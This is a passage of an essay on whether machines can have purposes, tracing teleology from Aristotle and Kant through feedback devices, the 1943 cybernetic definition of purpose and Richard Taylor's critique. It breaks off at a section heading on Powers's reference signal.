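# Can a machine have a purpose? The cybernetic account of goals, Hans Jonas's critique, and machine agency today

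## Purpose, mechanism and feedback before 1943

Teleology is explanation by ends or goals, such as saying that a bird gathers twigs to build a nest or that a knife has an edge for cutting. Philosophers also use the word for the property of being directed at an end. Whether a machine can have that property became a serious scientific question in the 1940s with the rise of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948. In 1943 he, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow had proposed that purposeful behaviour is behaviour that feedback corrects, so that a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in the same sense as an animal. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that such machines serve purposes without having any. Both sides took most of their concepts from older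 debates.

### Final causes

The German philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728, but the idea goes back to Aristotle, who distinguished four ways of explaining why a thing is as it is. Ernst von Glasersfeld sets them out in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). The material cause of a bronze statue is the bronze. Its formal cause is the shape that makes it a statue. Its efficient cause is whatever gave the metal that shape, such as the sculptor's work. Its final cause is the end for which the sculptor made it, perhaps to honour a god. Modern science kept the efficient cause and dismissed the other three.

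A final cause seems to produce an event that comes before it. If a woman walks to a shop to buy bread, the purchase is supposed to explain the walk, but it has not happened yet. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, whom von Glasersfeld quotes, described teleology in this sense as the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization", and called it a species of superstition. Bertrand Russell complained more mildly that asking what earlier circumstances caused an event had led to scientific knowledge, while asking what purpose it served had not.

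The woman's case is easy to explain. Her present wish for bread and her memory of where the shop is get her walking, and both exist before she sets out. Von Glasersfeld gives this answer, using examples such as retrieving toothpaste from behind a basin, in which past experience guides the action rather than a future event. But this answer places the purpose in a mind that has had experiences, so it does not explain a plant's growth towards maturity or show whether a machine can have a purpose.

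Another response was to deny that causation runs only forwards. A physicist can use a physical law to calculate earlier states from later ones as well as later from earlier, so perhaps purpose is ordinary causation viewed in reverse. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry rejected this in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) with the example of a falling body. Its speed is v = gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time since the fall began. The speed at each moment therefore depends on how long the body has been falling, not on whether it will keep falling. A physicist can calculate earlier speeds from a later one, but only because the later speed depended on what came before it.

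Perry also denied that "tendencies" show purpose. A slowing body tends to come to rest and cooling water tends to freeze, but the rest and the ice do nothing to bring about the stages that precede them. He argued that an event occurs for the sake of a result only if it depends on having that prospective result and no other. He then applied this demanding condition to machines.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic purpose

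A knife is for cutting because people make and use knives to cut. Its purpose is extrinsic, meaning that the knife serves it for someone else. An animal looking for food seems to have an intrinsic purpose, meaning one of its own, since the food is for the animal and nobody had to assign it the task of eating.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds a distinction between organisms and artifacts in both Aristotle and Immanuel Kant. Aristotle explained it by the nature of living things, which have souls, but early modern philosophers found that explanation unintelligible. Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), explained it by how organisms are put together. He granted that organisms and artifacts both have an intricate order that matter left to itself would be very unlikely to form. But organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, which no artifact did. Each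 part of an organism is both a means to the other parts and an end that they serve. For example, the heart drives blood through the lungs, which supply the oxygen the heart needs to keep beating. The wheels of a watch move one another but don't make or repair one another.

Kant held that people cannot make sense of organisms without judging them as if they were purposes of nature, but he did not assert that nature really contains purposes.

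### How a governor and a thermostat work

Negative feedback is control in which the gap between a system's current state and its set state drives a correction that reduces the gap. For example, if a household thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room cools to 18, the thermostat turns on the heating to bring the room back towards 20.

1. A sensor registers the temperature. In older thermostats this is a strip of two metals that bends as it cools.
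2. The position of the dial supplies the set value, 20 degrees, by fixing how far the strip must bend before it closes an electrical contact.
3. The difference between the set value and the measured value is the error, here 20 − 18 = 2 degrees.
4. The closed contact starts the furnace, which supplies the correction. As the room warms, the strip bends back, the contact opens and the furnace stops.

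The thermostat in this example responds only to whether the room is too cold. The speed governor that the Scottish engineer James Watt devised for the steam engine in 1788 also responds to how large the error is. Early engines sped up or slowed down with every change in steam pressure or load. Gary Cziko's chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* describes how the governor corrects this. The engine turns a vertical shaft with a metal ball hanging on either side. If the load lightens and the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. If a heavier load slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens wider. The balls are the sensor and the change in steam is the correction. The weight of the balls and the geometry of the linkage set the desired speed, which no part of the governor records as a number.

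The principle is much older than Watt. In the third century BC, Ktesibios of Alexandria needed a steady flow for a water clock, so he kept the water in its supply vessel at a constant level with a device much like the float valve in a modern toilet tank. When the level fell, the float sank and opened the valve, and the incoming water then lifted the float and closed the valve. Harold Black of Bell Laboratories applied the idea to electronics in 1927, using negative feedback to keep telephone amplifiers stable as their vacuum tubes aged. Positive feedback instead drives a system to an extreme, as when a microphone is too near its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

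Cziko notes that the valve in a toilet tank "does in a sense close itself", because its opening lets in the water that shuts it. This circular causation bears on the old objection that final causes would require the future to act on the present. A thermostat switches the furnace on or off in response to the current temperature, so the room can reach 20 degrees, and return there after someone opens a window, without any future state acting on the furnace.

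### Perry, Tolman and the purposive behaviourists

Perry saw the philosophical interest of such devices a quarter of a century before the cyberneticians did. He first ruled out some false examples. A candle flame regains its shape after a gust of wind because the wind drops and the original causes continue, not because the flame counteracts the gust. A house with a thermostat is different, because the cold triggers a mechanism that cancels the cold's effect. Perry found the same pattern in the cough that clears the larynx and in the faster breathing that follows a build-up of carbon dioxide. He thought it irrelevant that people design thermostats, since such a mechanism might in principle have arisen in nature.

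Perry put the pattern into a formula, E + R = C, where E is the action of the environment, R the response and C a result that follows a constant rule. If an open window cools a room by three degrees and the furnace warms it by three, the sum is zero. In growth, the sum is the next step in a series. Perry imagined an environment that contributes 1, 3, 5 and 2 in turn, and an organism that responds with 1, 0, −1 and 3, so the totals are 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 10 at maturity. He also allowed for responses that begin early, as when a bird flies south and the whole journey offsets the whole winter, although its first movements do not offset the first autumn chill.

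Perry thought it would not be nonsense to call any of this purpose, or even to call the set temperature "good" and the open window "bad". He preferred to keep the word "purpose" for something more, because none of these cases met his condition. In the formula, the response varies with the environment, and the result follows the rule. "Given the constant result as a law," he wrote, "the response occurs because of the stimulus." A furnace starts because the strip has cooled, and it would start even if a fault kept its heat from reaching the room. The result does affect the next reading, and the furnace stops because the room has warmed, but past success in warming the room is not why the device uses heating.

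Perry thought that learning supplied what was missing. His later papers, which Nahas summarises, distinguish a "higher propensity", which keeps an animal trying and determines what will count as success, from the "lower propensity" to perform one particular act. For Perry, one can properly speak of means and ends when an animal settles on an act because that act has succeeded. His argument excludes the thermostat because it cannot learn, but leaves open whether a machine that can learn has a purpose.

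Perry belonged to a loose group, largely trained or employed at Harvard, that Nahas calls the purposive behaviourists. Behaviourism was the movement to base psychology on observable conduct instead of introspection. Its best-known advocate, John B. Watson, defined responses as muscle contractions and gland secretions. Edward Tolman answered in *A New Formula for Behaviorism* (1922) that an account in those terms would be "a mere physiology". He agreed with Watson that private feelings never pass from one person to another and so cannot be scientific data. But he thought psychologists could deal with motive and purpose if they described conduct as conduct rather than as physiology.

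In his 1920 paper *Instinct and Purpose*, Tolman discussed an experiment in which the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut a hungry kitten in a box with food outside. The kitten squeezed, bit and clawed, sometimes for eight or ten minutes, until one of these movements happened to release the door and it went out and ate. Tolman argued that hunger sets up an internal state that makes the animal ready to perform many different acts. The acts vary and continue until one of them leads to the removal of the hunger, which also ends the internal state. In his account, the state provides the purpose, the acts are the means, and the ending of the state is the fulfilment. Tolman explicitly disagreed with Perry in holding that the struggle was purposive even if the kitten learned nothing from it.

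Tolman later moved closer to Perry. His book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932) defined purpose by persistence and docility (teachableness), a definition that even a single-celled *Paramecium* meets. In the autobiography that forms the body of Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), he says that he borrowed the idea from Perry and used "purpose" in a "quite non-metaphysical and non-teleological sense". His student Zing-Yang Kuo nevertheless accused him of inferring purposes from behaviour while claiming to observe them in it. According to Nahas, Tolman conceded the point and by 1928 was defending purpose as an inference with objective grounds.

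Edwin Holt, Perry's colleague at Harvard, required much less for purpose than either man did. He imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on each side, each spot working the fin on the opposite side. With one spot and one fin it would only turn in a circle, but with two of each, a fin stroke corrects every swerve away from the light, and the creature swims towards it. Holt counted this as purposive because nobody can describe what the creature is doing without mentioning the light.

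The 1943 definition closely resembles Holt's. Like Tolman, Wiener took courses that Holt and Perry taught at Harvard between 1911 and 1913, and he later corresponded with Perry. Nahas admits that the evidence of direct influence is limited and circumstantial. Wiener was not inclined to acknowledge a debt, and in 1942 he wrote to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that "no behaviorist has ever really understood the possibilities of behavior".

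Kant's distinction did not fit easily with these accounts. In 1916, a year before Perry, the Princeton psychologist Howard Warren compared purposive action with the working of a governor, and added that a self-regulating system is purposive only in so far as someone has given it the purpose. Perry quoted with approval William James's remark that a mind "not only serves a final purpose, but brings a final purpose". A householder chooses 20 degrees and the furnace supplies the heat, but an observer who records only the room's return to 20 degrees cannot tell that the householder, rather than the furnace, chose the temperature. The question remained whether a system that corrects itself towards an end thereby has an end of its own.

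## A target-seeking torpedo: purpose defined as negative feedback

### The anti-aircraft predictor

The 1943 definition of purpose grew out of a wartime gunnery problem. An anti-aircraft shell could take up to 20 seconds to reach a bomber, and a bomber flying at 100 metres a second covers two kilometres in that time. Gunners therefore had to aim ahead of the aircraft. In September 1940 Wiener, who taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to the head of American war research to volunteer. He and Bigelow then worked on a predictor, a device that would use an aircraft's tracked path to calculate where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived.

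The simplest way to predict a plane's path is to extend it in a straight line, but pilots start to dodge once the first shell bursts. As Wiener (1948) explains in *Cybernetics*, he thought even a dodging pilot was partly predictable, because too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out or breaks up the plane, the plane takes time to respond to its controls, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. Wiener and Bigelow therefore treated prediction as a statistical problem. They looked for the calculation that would minimize the average squared error of the forecast, given the regularities in such paths. They found that the better an apparatus followed smooth curves, the more easily small irregularities set it oscillating.

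The predictor was no use as a weapon. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian Peter Galison says that it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and that data from one pilot did little to predict another. But the officials who saw it found even those few seconds uncanny, because the machine seemed to anticipate the pilot's intentions. Wiener could not question the enemy pilot, so he modelled pilot and plane as one self-correcting machine, and then modelled the Allied gunner the same way. According to Galison, Wiener began to wonder whether intention was nothing more than self-correction.

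Successful prediction is weak evidence for that idea, since tide tables predict the tides and the sea has no intentions. Galison replies that Wiener thought a good enough predicting machine could reproduce everything there is to intention, with no need for a further mental state. On this reading, Wiener did not think that everything predictable has intentions.

### The classification of behaviour

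Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, extended this way of studying a pilot to everything that behaves. In their "behavioristic" method, they study only an object's inputs (outside events that change it) and outputs (changes it produces in its surroundings). They leave its structure and inner organisation to what they call "functional" study. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. That covers almost everything, so they narrow it by repeatedly dividing it in two and keeping one part.

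They begin by calling behaviour active if the object itself is the source of the energy in its output, and passive if it is not. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because, although it steers with its wings, it draws on the energy of the air.

Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a "final condition" in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a torpedo, the goal would be contact with a ship.

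"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to behave at random. A clock serves a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can also be fired at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works. By contrast, the paper calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". Engineers coined the word "servomechanism" for such machines, according to the paper.

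Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which signals from the goal hold back outputs that would otherwise go beyond it. A snake striking at a frog has a goal but no feedback, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. The paper puts in the same class a machine that is set to run into a lamp but cannot detect light.

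Feedback behaviour may also be predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Prediction requires information about time as well as space. According to "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it can judge only distance from the scent.

Finally, the order of a prediction depends on how many paths the animal or machine must foresee. The cat's prediction is first-order because the cat foresees only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. The anti-aircraft gunner's task is also second-order by this count. Shooting with a sling or a bow is higher-order still. The paper suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot manage the third or fourth order, and that this may be part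 of what separates them from human beings.

### Machines and organisms

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admit that each division in their classification of behavior picks out one feature arbitrarily and groups together everything that lacks it. They defend the classification partly because it applies equally well to machines and living things. They had found no quality that all organisms have and all machines lack, only narrower differences, such as that no machine of 1943 could write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary and no known animal rolled on wheels.

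They found deep differences in structure. Organisms are made largely of proteins and other big, complex molecules, while machines are mostly metal. Electric currents are usually carried by electrons in machines and by ions in organisms. Machines extend what they can do mainly by working fast, and organisms by having many parts work at once. A television receiver of the time built up its picture point by point, at about 20 million points a second. No nerve fibre can carry more than about a thousand impulses a second, but the human eye has some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side. In the paper's words, "the ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat," but given these differences, an engineer copying an animal would use metal and vacuum tubes for the time being, though chemists might one day do better.

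They do not treat any of these differences as relevant to purpose, because they examine only inputs and outputs, so a difference in inner organisation cannot count against the torpedo. Nahas similarly points out that the likeness between organisms and machines depended on defining purpose as a kind of behaviour. Putting the torpedo and the cat in the same class is therefore not independent evidence that both have purposes.

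### Avoiding backward causation

Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought that teleology had fallen into disrepute chiefly because people took it to imply a cause that comes after its effect. When scientists rejected such causes, they also discarded the concept of purpose, which the authors considered necessary for understanding some kinds of behaviour. Their definition does not require a later cause, because in teleological behaviour the object responds to its current error, as a thermostat does.

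Suppose a torpedo has a microphone on each side and steers towards the side where a ship's propellers sound louder, much as Holt's imaginary creature swam towards the light. If the ship is to the left, the left microphone picks up more sound, and the rudder turns the torpedo left until the two sides match. Each turn is explained by sound the ship has already made, so the explanation stays the same even if the ship escapes.

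"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the word "goal" for both the target ship and the final condition, which is the torpedo's collision with the ship. The signals "from the goal" that guide the torpedo come from the ship, which exists now. The collision lies in the future and sends no signals, so the account avoids backward causation.

The feedback definition also drops Perry's condition that the response must depend on its prospective result. The torpedo's rudder turns towards the louder sound whether or not such turns have ever led to a hit, so the torpedo would fail his test for the same reason as the furnace.

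The authors go further and say that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". This is a strange claim to make about a torpedo, since the sound obviously causes the rudder to turn. Nahas considers three interpretations:

- The authors may be contrasting the circular causation of feedback with the ordinary one-way kind. But they make the claim about all purposeful behaviour, including the snake's strike, which involves no feedback.
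- They may mean that talk of purpose is a useful description and does not explain anything.
- They may mean that causes belong to the functional study of a mechanism and purposes to the behaviouristic study of what it does, so that asking how a purpose causes a movement confuses the two.

Nahas thinks the last is most likely, because "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ends by stating that teleology concerns behaviour and not "functional relationships". In that case, the microphones and the rudder explain why the torpedo turns, while "seeking the ship" describes the kind of behaviour the turn belongs to. This also explains why the paper finds no conflict between teleology and determinism, since a torpedo can obey physical laws at every moment and still count as teleological.

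### Overshoot and tremor

Feedback can also make a machine miss its goal. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes a hypothetical machine that follows a moving light. If the machine turns too far, the light acts on it even more strongly from the other side and turns it back. If it overshoots again, the swings grow until it misses the light.

Simple arithmetic shows when this happens. Suppose each correction subtracts k times the current error. An error e then becomes e − ke, or (1 − k)e, and the next correction multiplies it by (1 − k) again. A change of sign means the machine has crossed to the other side of the target.

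| k | Successive errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | The machine closes in smoothly |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | It overshoots but settles down |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | It swings back and forth indefinitely |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | The swings keep growing |

The error dies away only if k is between 0 and 2. If each correction responds to the error one step earlier, k has to be below 1. A k of 1.5, which makes the error die away without this delay, now produces growing swings of 8, 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29. Wiener describes the same fault in the steering engines of ships, where delay and too strong a correction can make the rudder swing wildly until the mechanism breaks down.

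Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness had this effect on people, so that a patient who tried to pick up a pencil would overshoot it and go into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that one did. Doctors called it purpose tremor, and it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The patient seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. The three men found the resemblance so vivid that they suggested the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

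Wiener's book adds the opposite case, tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis in which damage to the spinal cord cuts off the sense of where the limbs are. The patient has strong muscles but has to watch his legs to walk, and he falls over if blindfolded. He has lost feedback, whereas Wiener supposed that the cerebellar patient receives feedback but responds to it out of proportion. Together the two illnesses support Wiener's view that voluntary movement is a circular process, which runs from the nervous system to the muscles and back through the senses.

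In 1946 Wiener and Rosenblueth tested the comparison on cats. They attached a thigh muscle to a loaded lever and tapped it, which set off a rhythmic contraction called clonus. Using measurements of single nerve impulses and engineers' methods for oscillating servomechanisms, they calculated a rate of about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly fell between 12 and 17. Wiener considered this excellent agreement, though he was still repeating the experiments when he wrote. The researchers had disconnected the higher parts of the cats' brains, however, so the contractions were a reflex rather than a failed attempt to do something. The experiment is therefore evidence that muscles work by feedback, but it doesn't show that feedback amounts to purpose.

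Later research has changed the explanation of the tremor. *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged* describes the same overshooting and oscillation but finds that feedback control still works. Feedback from the limbs always arrives late, so people seem to rely on a learned model of the body to predict where a moving arm is. Cerebellar damage may impair that prediction. *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* calls this a leading hypothesis and adds that patients still correct their movements well when an experimenter disturbs the feedback.

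The 1943 comparison therefore still describes the movement well, but the guess about the cause was at best incomplete. Too strong a correction and a failure to allow for delay can both produce growing swings. Watching the hand was not enough to find the fault, which suggests a limit to a method that ignores inner organisation.

### Two strains in the definition

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, yet calls the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". An intrinsic property does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The paper admits that its definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but defends the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to her mouth, not which muscles to contract. The paper therefore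 calls her purpose a "physiological fact". It adds that an experimenter who stimulates the motor region of her brain can make her arm move without giving her a purpose.

This defence works for people because they are aware of acting voluntarily. It relies on that awareness and on events inside the brain, which the behaviouristic method was supposed to leave aside. It offers no comparable fact about the torpedo.

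The word "intrinsic" also means less here than it did in the older contrast between organisms and artifacts, where an intrinsic purpose was a purpose of the thing's own. In this case it means only that the torpedo's own mechanism guides it to the target, whereas a gunner has to point a gun. A navy chose the aim of sinking the ship and built the torpedo to carry it out, so that aim is not the torpedo's own. The cyberneticians' *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences* likewise defines servomechanisms as devices that receive the state they are to seek through signals "from some other source".

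The other difficulty concerns feedback. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", yet one of its two classes of purposeful behaviour has no feedback. Nahas suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses. In the loose sense, a signal from the goal is needed at some point, and the snake meets this requirement because it sees the frog before it strikes. In the strict sense, signals must keep correcting the movement while it is under way, and the snake receives none in time to do this.

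This explains the snake but not the machine that cannot detect light, which never receives a signal from the lamp. Only the person who aimed the machine knew where the lamp was. The machine is in the same position as an aimed gun, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says is not purposeful in itself. To be consistent, the paper would have to count both as purposeful or neither. Counting neither would preserve its claim that purpose needs feedback, but the purpose would then belong to the person who aimed the gun or the machine.

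### The Macy conferences

Rosenblueth had already presented these ideas in New York in 1942, at a meeting on the nervous system sponsored by the Josiah Macy Foundation. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch heard him there and later arranged with the foundation for a series of conferences on feedback. McCulloch chaired the ten conferences, held between March 1946 and April 1953, which brought together mathematicians, engineers, psychologists and anthropologists. At the first, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, John von Neumann described the new digital computers, Wiener spoke on self-regulating machines, and Rosenblueth again explained purposive behaviour.

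Purpose soon became a minor subject at the Macy conferences. The second and third had "Teleological Mechanisms" in their titles, but the organisers dropped the phrase for the fourth, in October 1947, and did not bring it back. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy later sorted the discussions by topic. He counted seven on analogies between organisms and machines, and seventeen on whether a logic machine is a good model of the brain and the computer.

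An exchange in 1951 shows how narrowly two of the three authors understood purpose. Herbert Birch, who studied communication in animals, said that true communication involves anticipation and intentionality. Rosenblueth and Bigelow objected that these were ambiguous mentalist notions. They had restored the word "purpose" to scientific use, but only as a name for a pattern of behaviour.

Wiener's *Cybernetics* brought the movement a much larger public. He took the name from the Greek for "steersman", which is also the root of "governor", partly because James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors was the first important paper on feedback. In 1949 the physicist Heinz von Foerster proposed that the conferences adopt the name. The others agreed enthusiastically, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

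Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, considers the 1943 paper central to the founding of the field. It is still cited now that the conferences are over, and Nahas estimates that philosophers and scientists cite it more than any other modern work on teleology.

Some of those who attended worried that the group had become too sure of itself. At the seventh conference, in March 1950, the Chicago physiologist Ralph Gerard introduced his paper *Some of the Problems Concerning Digital Notions in the Central Nervous System* by warning that the group had moved rather sharply from an "as if" spirit, in which it tried out any idea that seemed stimulating, to an "is" idiom. Members were making much the same statements as before, but "now saying them as if they were so". He thought they had a duty to label guesses as guesses, especially in front of a credulous public. McCarty (2022) quotes the passage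 at length in *the slippery cliff* and calls the change a cliff because it was too sudden to be a slope.

Gerard was introducing a paper about models of the brain, but his distinction also applies to the torpedo, where the change happened within a page or so rather than over years. On the first page of the 1943 paper, purposeful behaviour is behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, but on the second page some machines "are intrinsically purposeful".

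## A car that follows a man: the exchange between Richard Taylor and the cyberneticians

In 1950, Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked almost every part of the 1943 paper. The October issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener without Bigelow, and Taylor's rejoinder. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, explained that the essay had gained an importance not fully apparent in 1943, because cybernetics had since won a following among scientists and the public. Wiener's own book on cybernetics added little about purpose, and Cziko points out in *The Things We Do* that its index lists the word only for purpose tremor.

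### Taylor's objections

Taylor thought the definitions covered too much. He noted that if behaviour is any change in an object with respect to its surroundings, a still object behaves whenever things move around it. A milestone, for example, behaves when a cart goes past. The definition of a goal is just as loose, because it requires a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with something else, but the paper never defines "correlation". Taylor took the word in its ordinary sense of standing in some mutual relationship. A boulder that rolls down a hill and stops against a wall would then reach such a final condition.

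The obvious defence is that the ship's noise guides the torpedo, whereas the wall did nothing to guide the boulder. Edit Rózsahegyi interprets the cyberneticians this way in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (1969), a Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an inner goal. On her reading, a final condition is a goal only if it is part of how the thing works.

This defence depends entirely on negative feedback. Taylor restated that idea without mentioning a goal, as a process in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. A lake fits this description, because when the water rises, more of it pours over the outlet, which checks the rise. Yet hardly anyone would say that the lake is trying to keep its level. The 1943 paper rules out the lake only by measuring error "with reference to a relatively specific goal",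 and a goal is what the paper was meant to define.

Taylor also objected that the goal may not exist. An alchemist can search for the philosopher's stone, and a knight for the Holy Grail. Both searches are purposeful, but no signals come from the stone or the Grail. Rosenblueth and colleagues had written that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time" if a goal is to be attained. The same passage claims that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback, so it would not help a defender to point out that the alchemist never attains his goal. Goals that people do attain raise the same problem if they do not exist yet, as when a couple saving for an unbuilt house receive no signals from it.

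The philosopher Israel Scheffler later added the example of someone who tries to become humbler every day. According to Rózsahegyi, Taylor thought such cases made the value of the whole concept doubtful, while Scheffler concluded only that the concept fits behaviour with a target object and fails elsewhere. The examples support Scheffler's conclusion. They show that a purpose does not need an object that sends signals, but they do not show that the torpedo, which has such an object, lacks a purpose.

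Even where there is an object, it may not be the goal. Taylor held that a torpedo aims at the ship's destruction, not at the ship. But the microphones and rudder would steer a torpedo with no explosive along the same path. The navy wants the ship destroyed, and people include destruction in the description because they know what torpedoes are for. Taylor also objected more generally that nobody can identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in a human purpose. A torpedo's run may end in contact with a hull, an explosion, a hole and silence from the propellers, and nothing in the torpedo's movement marks one of these results as the goal.

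### The reply

Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper, and they rebuked him for not saying what he meant by purpose. To defend purposeful machines, they used an example that Cziko quotes at the head of *The Engineering of Purpose*. A car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. The question relied on their 1943 method, and Rózsahegyi cites their insistence in the reply that one recognises purpose from the act, not from the structure of whatever performs it.

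The example is persuasive about the car's movements. The man has to dodge in the same way whoever or whatever is steering, and an engineer could plot both cars' corrections on the same graph. But the example assumes from the start that the car has a clear purpose, and Taylor doubted that anyone could find such a purpose in the movements alone.

Rosenblueth and Wiener also denied that a machine's goal is simply its designer's goal. A weapon, for example, might kill innocent people against its designer's intentions. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites this example to explain why theories of this kind do not let the designer's intentions fix the goal. He adds that a self-correcting system might arise by accident, with no designer. Appealing to the designer would also defeat the aim of explaining teleological notions in other terms, because the designer's intention is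 itself a teleological notion.

Suppose a torpedo steers towards the loudest propellers it can detect, and these belong to a hospital ship. Its target then differs from the one the navy wanted, but this does not show that the torpedo has a purpose of its own. A gun can also kill a bystander against its maker's wishes. The torpedo differs from the gun in correcting its course on the way.

In their examples, Rosenblueth and Wiener usually named an object as the machine's goal, such as the source of the sound a torpedo follows, the rabbit a mechanical dog chases, or the light a machine steers by. But they added that a machine that steers by light may either seek it or avoid it. Rózsahegyi argues that the light itself therefore cannot be the goal, since it is the same in both cases and only the machine's final relation to it differs. A small change can reverse that relation. Holt's imaginary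 swimmer would swim away from the light if each light-sensitive spot worked the fin on its own side instead of the opposite one.

Rosenblueth and Wiener did revise their classification. In 1943 they had looked for purpose only in active behaviour, but they now accepted that passive behaviour can be purposeful too, as when a compass needle turns north. The needle has no power supply, but it returns to the same direction from any starting position. The change made the classification more consistent, because where a thing gets its energy has no obvious bearing on whether it has a purpose. It also made Taylor's complaint about breadth harder to answer. If a compass needle behaves purposefully, it is hard to deny that a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl does too.

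### Desire and belief

In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some difficulties and agreed that he should have stated his own view. He then turned the car example against the cyberneticians, in an argument that Rózsahegyi summarises. An observer sees a car follow a pedestrian, gain on him and hit him. What the observer saw fits three explanations. The driver may have meant to run the man down, he may have meant only to frighten him, or the brakes may have failed, in which case hitting the man was nobody's purpose.

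Watching for longer would help. If the man runs behind a tree and the car swerves after him, failed brakes become an unlikely explanation. Telling a murderer from a bully is harder, because both chase the man until the last metre, and a bully who misjudges the distance also hits him. If the car is mechanical, an engineer can open the bonnet and check whether its controls are set to turn away at the last moment. But Rosenblueth and Wiener could not use this test, because they had insisted on judging purpose by an object's behaviour, not its structure.

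Taylor himself held that behaviour is purposive if it arises from a desire for some future state and a belief about how to bring that state about. Norman Malcolm explains purposive behaviour similarly in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*. A creature has a goal, believes that a certain behaviour is required to achieve it, and therefore behaves that way. The murderer wants the man dead and believes that driving on will kill him, while the bully wants to scare the man and believes that he can stop in time. The driver whose brakes have failed wants to stop but cannot.

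This account easily explains how someone can pursue a goal that does not exist. The alchemist's desire for the stone and his belief that some mixture in his furnace might produce it both exist, even though the stone does not. The account is also consistent with Taylor's observation that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are, a fact that is hard to explain if purpose is defined as a pattern in behaviour.

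Animals are a harder test because a cat chasing a mouse seems to want the mouse and to believe that it is running in a certain direction, but cannot put this into words. Taylor did not require it to. He used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor treated desire similarly. In this sense a cat can have beliefs about mice, and a snake striking at a frog might believe that the frog will stay put for a moment. But if a belief only has to show in what a thing does, one could equally say that a torpedo turning left believes the ship is on its left.

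The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks that the concepts of belief and desire must apply less and less as animals get simpler. They apply strongly to people and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and not at all to some simpler animals, which can be described with weaker analogues. To explain this, he places the theory of belief and desire within a broader theory of goals. Taylor used desire and belief to say what a purpose is, whereas Bennett needs an account of goal-directed behaviour before he can say which creatures have beliefs and desires.

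Taylor's account is therefore convincing for people, but how it applies to everything else depends on what counts as a belief. If beliefs have to be conscious thoughts, it excludes the torpedo along with many animals that look for food. If they can be tacit, it includes the cat but gives no clear reason to exclude the torpedo. A defender could say that the cat feels hungry and the torpedo feels nothing, but that makes feeling the test of purpose, which is a different theory. Rózsahegyi thinks Taylor was obviously right about conscious human action, but wrong to use it to dismiss the machines without asking what a more limited, specialised idea of purpose might explain about them.

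### Powers's reference signal

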